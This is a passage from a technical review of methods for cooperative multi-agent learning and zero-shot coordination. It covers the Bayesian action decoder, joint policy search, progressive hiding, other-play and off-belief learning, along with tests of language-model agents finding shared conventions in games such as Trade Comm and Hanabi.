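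CAPI also starts with more information than Q-learning. It uses the rules to calculate expected rewards and update beliefs, while Q-learning uses only the outcomes of the deals it plays. The results therefore show that a team with an exact model of the game can find a perfect convention by planning, but not that CAPI learns from experience fifty thousand times as fast.

### The Bayesian action decoder in larger games

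CAPI's input grows too quickly for a game such as Hanabi, where two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints to help each other play the cards in order. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Bayesian action decoder, or BAD, which handles Hanabi by approximating both the belief and the policy.

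BAD keeps separate probabilities for each card position, rather than one for every combination of hands, and treats the positions as nearly independent. After an action, it samples hands from the current belief (3,000 in training) and checks which of them would have led to that action under the prescription. Like CAPI's, its policy has a separate row for each private observation, but BAD improves the policy by gradient ascent on the payoff rather than by comparing thousands of candidates.

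BAD also lets the players explore without confusing each other. It picks a whole prescription at random, using a seed the players share. Both copies of the coordinator therefore pick the same prescription, and Bob can interpret even an experimental signal correctly.

In two-player Hanabi, BAD averaged 24.174 points out of 25 and got a perfect score in 58.6 per cent of games. Foerster and colleagues found that the players conveyed about 40 per cent of their information through conventions. For example, a hint about red or yellow cards usually meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The rest of the information came from the literal content of the hints and from counting cards.

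This success did not require explicit beliefs. Under a stricter rule that gives no points to a team that makes three mistakes, BAD scored about 23.92, while the best players in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* scored 24.08 with a simpler method that tracks no public belief. BAD had trained under the more lenient rule, which may explain part of the difference.

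BAD does less well in a game small enough to solve by hand. It averages about 9.5 in game E of the Tiny Hanabi Suite, where a perfect team earns 10 and a team that doesn't communicate can earn 8. Foerster and colleagues used exact beliefs in this game, so approximating the belief can't be the cause. The more likely cause is that BAD improves a factored policy gradually, which can lead it to settle on the safe payoff of 8.

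Sokota's thesis also discusses SPARTA, a method by Lerer and colleagues that searches during play. It starts from an existing joint policy and looks for a better action for the player whose turn it is, assuming that everyone will follow that policy afterwards. It improved play in Hanabi considerably. In Trade Comm it would not help players who start from a silent convention, because a new signal is worthless if both players then make their old requests.

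### Changing several decisions along one path

Joint policy search keeps ordinary policies and needs no coordinator. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, start from a joint policy that another method has found, and change what the players do at several successive decisions. The difficulty is to evaluate such a combination without replaying the whole game, because an early change affects which later situations occur. Tian and colleagues show that the total change in payoff is exactly

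Σ π′(h) · [v(h, new action) − v(h)]

The sum covers every full game state h in which the acting player's policy has changed. π′(h) is the probability of reaching that state under the new joint policy, and v is the expected payoff under the old joint policy. The program computes the old values once and reuses them for every combination. In the tabular version, it accepts a combination only if the sum is positive, so the payoff never falls.

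Tian and colleagues didn't test Trade Comm, but their formula shows how the method could leave a silent convention there. In the two-item game, let both players always signal red and ask for their own kind of item, whatever they hear. The search could then try these four changes together:

| Change | Contribution to the payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice signals green when she has the lamp | 0 |
| Bob answers green when he has the kettle and has heard green | 0 |
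| After green and green, Alice offers the lamp for the kettle | 0 |
| After green and green, Bob offers the kettle for the lamp | 1/4 |

The players now win three deals out of four instead of two. The gain appears only once all four changes are in place. A second search can fix the remaining deal, in which Alice has the kettle and Bob has the lamp, so that the players win all four. Alice keeps signalling red for the kettle, Bob answers green if he has the lamp, and both adjust their requests.

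Joint policy search can still stop at a local optimum, because each search changes only one situation at each depth. Tian and colleagues mostly started the search from policies found by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from poker that repeatedly shifts each decision towards actions that would have scored higher. One test was a signalling game in which player 1 sees a number and sends it in binary, one digit at a time, and player 2 guesses it. The table gives average scores for that game and for Tiny Hanabi's game E.

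| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 64 numbers | 128 numbers | Game E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR alone | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 9.11 |
| CFR, then joint policy search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.50 |
| Advantage actor-critic | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 8.20 |
| BAD | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 9.47 |
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the signalling game, the players often agreed on codes for most of the numbers but not on what an unused code meant. Joint policy search fixes this by changing the sender's code and the receiver's guess together. The ordinary learners in Trade Comm seem to have stopped with similar gaps in their codes, so their policies might be a good starting point for joint policy search.

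Game E shows that the guarantee against getting worse can be a handicap. When Tian and colleagues estimated each change from a single sampled state per situation, the average score rose from 9.50 to a perfect 10. The estimates were noisy, so the program sometimes accepted a change for the worse, which let it escape a local optimum. With more samples, the score fell back towards 9.50. Tian and colleagues reported the best policy found during each sampled run, because the score could collapse from one step to the next.

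A sampled version also works in full contract bridge, where two partners bid against another pair. Tian and colleagues trained a bidding program by self-play and then tried three ways of improving it. Against ten independently trained opponents, further self-play gave an advantage of 0.27 International Match Points (IMPs) per deal, a search over one player's bids gave 0.37, and joint policy search gave 0.66. Researchers in computer bridge regard a gain of 0.1 as significant. The final program beat WBridge5, a former computer bridge champion, by 0.63 IMPs per deal. The test covered only the bidding and scored each contract as if everyone played with all the cards visible, an assumption WBridge5 does not make.

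### Showing the hidden items during training

Progressive hiding, by Heymann and Lanctot, begins with an easier game. People often teach a card game by playing a few rounds with the cards face up, and the method does something similar. During training, a player may use information that the real rules hide, but the program subtracts a penalty for relying on it. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − λ · ‖μ − Proj(μ)‖²

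where μ is the policy that uses the extra information. Proj(μ) is its average over everything the player couldn't tell apart in the real game, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The final answer is always the averaged policy, so the players can follow it under the real rules.

In two-item Trade Comm, suppose that both players can see both items in training and that their signals mean nothing. They can always make the right requests, for a reward of 1. But whether Alice asks for the lamp or the kettle then depends on Bob's item, which she shouldn't know. Averaging gives each request a probability of 1/2, so the squared difference is 1/2. The same holds for Bob, so the penalised score is 1 − λ. If the players' signals name their items exactly, Alice's request depends only on what she has heard, so there is no penalty and the score is 1.

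This gives the players a reason to signal before either has learned to respond to the other's signals. If Bob's signal identifies his item with probability q, the penalty on Alice's request is 2λq(1 − q), which shrinks as his signals become clearer.

Silent players who ignore the extra information score 1/2, so in this example they do better than players who peek if the penalty λ is above 1/2. If λ is very small, the players have little reason to stop peeking, and the averaged policy may be poor. If they never learn to signal, averaging leaves both of them guessing, and they score 1/4. Heymann and Lanctot chose a constant λ by trial and error in their early experiments.

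Heymann and Lanctot prove that a version of CFR works in the relaxed game if the team, treated as one player, remembers everything it has seen and done. In the real game the team doesn't have this full memory, because the player who acts for Bob must forget what Alice saw. The theorem bounds the regret in the relaxed game, including the penalty, but doesn't guarantee the best joint policy in the real game. Heymann and Lanctot say the method's main limitation is that it is local.

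Progressive hiding was tested on two very small versions of Trade Comm. One had two items and two utterances, and the other added a third item or a third utterance (the paper's text and caption disagree on which). Across 100 runs of each version, progressive hiding reached the best payoff more often and sooner than the same learner without extra information. Even a relaxed game that didn't meet the theorem's memory condition helped.

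The clearest improvement came in a cooperative version of matching pennies. Alice learns a hidden fact and chooses heads or tails. Bob sees her choice, then picks heads, tails or a safe pass. Early in training, Bob does best by passing, which removes Alice's reason to signal. In 1,000 attempts, CFR never learned to communicate within 400 episodes, while progressive hiding succeeded in 48 per cent.

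In Abstracted Tiny Bridge, the best of 50 progressive hiding runs reached 20.76. The best known policy without coordination earns 20.32 and CAPI reached nearly 21, so progressive hiding closed roughly two thirds of the gap between them. Heymann and Lanctot used 75 episodes and CAPI used 100,000, but these counts aren't comparable because each round of progressive hiding, in the published algorithm, updates every decision from expected payoffs, which takes far more computation than playing a single deal.

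## When separately trained players meet

The planner in the last section found a perfect convention in 30 of its 32 runs, but not necessarily the same one each time. If Alice comes from one run and Bob from another, Bob may misunderstand Alice, as the second Bob did when he confused her red with her green. This problem doesn't show up in self-play scores, but it does in cross-play, which pairs players from separate runs.

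Separately trained players can fail to coordinate even when none of them is stuck at a poor equilibrium. If each player already has a perfect convention with its own training partners, it can't score any higher with them, so more training of the same kind gives it no reason to change.

### Two perfect codes that do not fit

Suppose that every run of the twelve-item game ends with a perfect convention, and that all perfect codes are equally likely. Alice signals red for the lamp. This Bob learned his reading of red from someone else, so he takes it to mean the lamp with probability 1/12. Alice reads his reply correctly with probability 1/12 too. Both must be right, so

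expected cross-play score = 1/I × 1/I = 1/I²

With twelve items, separately trained pairs have an average chance of 1/144 of winning a deal, compared with 1 in self-play. Success varies widely between pairs. If Bob's code doesn't depend on what Alice has said, about 60 per cent of pairs never win a deal, because in at least one direction their codes disagree about every item.

Conventions that don't rely on messages work no better between players trained separately. One training run might pair lamps with clocks and another might pair lamps with kettles, so a deal between players from the two runs succeeds only if it fits both pairings.

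| What each run has learned, with 12 items | Self-play | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Offer your own item and guess the other | 1/144 | 1/144 |
| A silent convention with a random pairing | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| A perfect convention, with a separate random code for each player | 1 | 1/144 |
| A perfect convention, with one random code for both players | 1 | 1/72 |

These figures follow from the rules and assume that the runs share no bias towards particular codes. Real programs may favour some codes. If two designers ran the same deterministic program, with the items and signals in the same order, they would get identical players, but they would in effect have agreed on a code beforehand.

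The methods that find an optimum in training don't remove this problem. The planner works only if Alice and Bob hold matching copies of its plan. A correlated equilibrium requires them to agree on a distribution and to share the device that draws from it. If each player instead drew privately from an even mix of all perfect codes, they would be back at 1/144.

Training Alice against a large collection of such Bobs doesn't help either. Whatever she signals, only one Bob in twelve reads it correctly, and she learns nothing from a random Bob's replies.

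### A measured loss

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measured how much a player can lose when its training partners are replaced. They define a player's vulnerability as its payoff in training minus its payoff with the worst partners from a given set.

In one test, MacQueen and Wright used a three-player version of Tiny Hanabi with their own payoffs. Chance deals hand A or hand B, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 then sends one of two signals to players 2 and 3. All three players receive 1 if players 2 and 3 both choose the action that fits the hand, and 0 otherwise. MacQueen and Wright trained 30 teams from different random starts, each for 10,000 iterations, using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method known from poker. Some teams learned to use the first signal for hand A, and others learned to use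 the second. When players from different teams met, the largest loss was about 1, which is the whole payoff.

The average loss is smaller than this worst case. If both codes are equally common, three players from three different teams all use the same code one time in four, so they earn 1/4 on average.

The loss isn't always this large when separately trained players meet. MacQueen and Wright prove that it is small in games that are close to a sum of two-player contests, each with a fixed total payoff, provided that the players' strategies are also nearly in equilibrium within each contest. Three-player Leduc poker nearly met these conditions for the strategies that self-play found, and the bound on the loss there was about 0.03 on average. For their Tiny Hanabi game, the bound was 1. The best approximation found for that game gave every outcome a payoff of 1/2, which ignores the need to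 coordinate.

### Training against relabelled partners

Zero-shot coordination is the task of playing well with a stranger at the first meeting, when the designers have agreed on a training method but not on a policy. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so players from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. If the levers have no labels, strangers can single out only the 0.9 lever, so both should pull it.

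Their method, other-play, finds that lever by training each player with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. It looks for the joint policy (π₁, π₂) that maximises

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the average reward and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. A policy that depends on an arbitrary label then scores badly in training, just as it would with a stranger. The designer has to tell the program which relabellings are allowed.

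In Trade Comm, the obvious things to relabel are the signals. When Alice says red, Bob hears a colour chosen at random for each training deal. He can no longer learn anything about her item from her signal, so he names it correctly in his request at most one time in twelve. A perfect code now earns 1/144, while a silent convention still earns 1/12. Other-play therefore leads the players to give up on communication, which the remedies in earlier sections tried to prevent.

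Giving up is still not enough for strangers, because there are 12! silent pairings and all of them earn 1/12 in this kind of training. Two runs that chose different pairings could again fall to 1/144. Relabelling the items as well breaks the tie, provided that a lamp gets the same new name in both players' hands. "Ask for the same kind of item as your own" is then the only pairing that survives every relabelling. (With only two items, "ask for the other kind" survives too, and the tie remains.)

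A stricter reading of the rules removes even this. The reward never compares Alice's item with Bob's, so the game stays the same if one list of names covers her items and an unrelated list covers his. If the players can't tell that her lamp and his lamp are the same kind of thing, "your own kind" means nothing. What strangers can achieve in Trade Comm depends on what they have in common:

| What the strangers share | Best score with 12 items | How they reach it |
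|---|---|---|
| Names that link signals to items | 1 | Each names their own item |
| The kinds of item, but no meanings for the signals | 1/12 | Each asks for their own kind |
| Neither | 1/144 | Each offers their own item and guesses the other |

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that such ties are a general flaw in other-play. The original argument for other-play assumed a single best policy, but there can be several that are incompatible with each other. The researchers add a rule that breaks ties the same way in every run, and prove that the result is optimal when players share no labels. But they also object to their own solution, because an arbitrary rule for ties is itself a convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. They suggest that designers should be free to share high-level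 ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

Other-play does much better in Hanabi, where hints keep their literal meaning when the colours are relabelled. Hu and colleagues trained twelve players with each version of their method, varying the network and the random seed. Players trained with the simplified action decoder averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and an extra task that taught the players to recognise playable cards raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 when playing with the best other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program.

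Those strangers differed in little more than random seed and network size, whereas independent designers would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, with eight runs each. They discarded the 11 versions that scored below 5 even in self-play. Among the other 11, players averaged 4.89 with partners trained with the same version and 4.85 with partners trained with different ones. Differences in code barely lowered scores, though the test covered only one game and one underlying learning method.

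Special training partners may not always be necessary. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), a program called R3D2 learned by ordinary self-play and played well with copies of itself trained in other runs, while an older program, R2D2, did not. The paper attributes the difference to how R3D2 represents the game. The method in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) instead rewards players for keeping their choices random, which leads them to treat interchangeable labels alike. In Trade Comm, a player who treats all signals alike can't use them as a code, so this method's best possible score is the same as other-play's.

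### Reading nothing into a signal

Off-belief learning removes arbitrary codes without needing a list of relabellings. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually uniformly random play. A new policy, π₁, chooses the best action assuming that everyone has followed π₀ so far and will follow π₁ from now on. A random player's moves don't depend on what it holds, so a player following π₁ infers nothing about hidden items from a partner's choice of move. It uses only what the rules reveal, such as the colour of a card after a hint in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues call such a policy grounded.

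A given starting policy π₀ provably leads to exactly one policy π₁ if players choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value. Separate runs should therefore end with the same policy. Designers can also repeat the procedure, using π₁ as the next starting policy, so that players gradually learn to draw conclusions from one another's moves.

A small game shows how off-belief learning differs from self-play. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, by switching it on or leaving it off, without reducing the reward. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5. Players trained by self-play used the light. In cross-play among ten runs, about half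 the pairs earned 10 and the others −10. With off-belief learning, Alice removed the wall, and every pair earned 5.

Trade Comm has no wall that Alice can remove to show Bob what she holds. At the first level, Bob treats her signal as random and learns nothing from it, so she has no reason to prefer one signal to another. Each player offers the item they hold and guesses which item to request, which scores 1/144 with any partner. Second-level players interpret signals as if first-level players had sent them, but first-level players signal at random, so higher levels do no better. The players also don't learn to request the same kind of item they hold, because each treats the other's request as a guess. Self-play and cross-play scores match only because the self-play score has fallen from 1 to 1/144.

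Hanabi gives off-belief learning much more to work with. This table shows average scores with a player's own partner, with players from other runs of the same method, and with a program that imitates human games:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified action decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
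| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

By the fourth level, the players had almost the same self-play score as players trained with other-play, and they scored higher with partners they hadn't trained with. Players at level 1 scored nearly 21, so a team can earn most of Hanabi's points without any conventions, whereas in Trade Comm it can earn almost nothing without them.

### Shared names

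People often coordinate through details that have nothing to do with the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York should meet. They can solve the problem by going to a focal point, a place that stands out to both, even though the payoff is the same wherever they meet. Other-play ignores such details because it assumes that the players have no common labels.

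The hint-guess game rewards players for using features that hints and targets share. One player sees which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint. In the versions used in *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), hints and targets are described by the same two features, so a player can point to a red card by showing a red card, without any agreement in advance. Trade Comm would be as easy if its signals were the names of the items, such as "lamp", "kettle" and "clock".

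Language models can use the meanings of such words, so they might find focal points that other learners miss. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine main coordination problems, using language models in two ways. Text agents read a description of the game, their role and the moves so far, then chose an action. Code agents read the description and wrote a program for both players. The main comparison of code agents used Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

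The code agents' prompts included a warning that their programs would play with independently written ones, possibly from other models, and that incompatible conventions often cause failure. The programs still did much worse with such partners in most games. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Game | Both players from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
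|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Signalling over ten rounds | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi, game E | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In the cat-and-dog game, removing the wall would have guaranteed a payoff of 5. The code agents identified this option, but most relied on the light instead because removing the wall reduced the payoff. Many listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit bulb meant a dog.

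The last row is the clearest success for shared names. Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs of game E so that two opposite codes both earn 10, which should make it harder for strangers to coordinate. But the cards were named 1 and 2 and the useful actions A and C, and the models independently matched A with 1 and C with 2. Other-play can't use the order of the names and would take the safe 8.

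The same habit hurts in the original game E, where the best code is the reverse of the alphabetical one. The alphabetical code earns at most 7.5, less than the 8 from the safe option. Some programs chose a code by its payoff and others chose the alphabetical one. The same conflict appeared in a lever game where one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

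Text agents had trouble even with copies of themselves. In the cat-and-dog game, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent when told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy. Newer models were not consistently better. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74 per cent of the time, Grok 4.5 49 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11 per cent. In hint-guess, however, text agents matched human players.

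Adding a few principles to the prompt, which told the models to avoid any convention they could swap for an equivalent one, helped in some games. In the cat-and-dog game, every pairing of four models as text agents then earned exactly 5, and the score for code agents from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. But the principles also ruled out useful conventions. In the Tiny Hanabi game with two good codes, the cross-play score between models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. In ten rounds of signalling, where partners have time to build a code together, the score for two copies of GPT-5.2 as text agents fell from 82.71 to 50 because they took the safe option every time.

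Hayler and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so it remains unclear whether shared data gives language models common conventions. Pairs of programs written by the same model offer a partial test, because the training is then identical on both sides. In the cat-and-dog game, such pairs averaged 10.00 for Gemini 3 Pro but −7.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Each average comes from only three pairs, but Claude's is enough to show that identical training doesn't guarantee a common code. Models from different companies did agree when the names suggested one obvious order and the payoffs didn't favour another.

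Trade Comm was not among the games. If its items and signals were both numbered 1 to 12, language models would probably choose the matching numbers and win nearly every deal. Using colours as signals for objects would be riskier, because alphabetical order can pair them differently in different languages. In English, it pairs blue with the clock, green with the kettle and red with the lamp. In German, it pairs *Blau* with *Kessel* (kettle), *Grün* with *Lampe* (lamp) and *Rot* with *Uhr* (clock). If one player used the English order and the other used the German, they would lose every deal.
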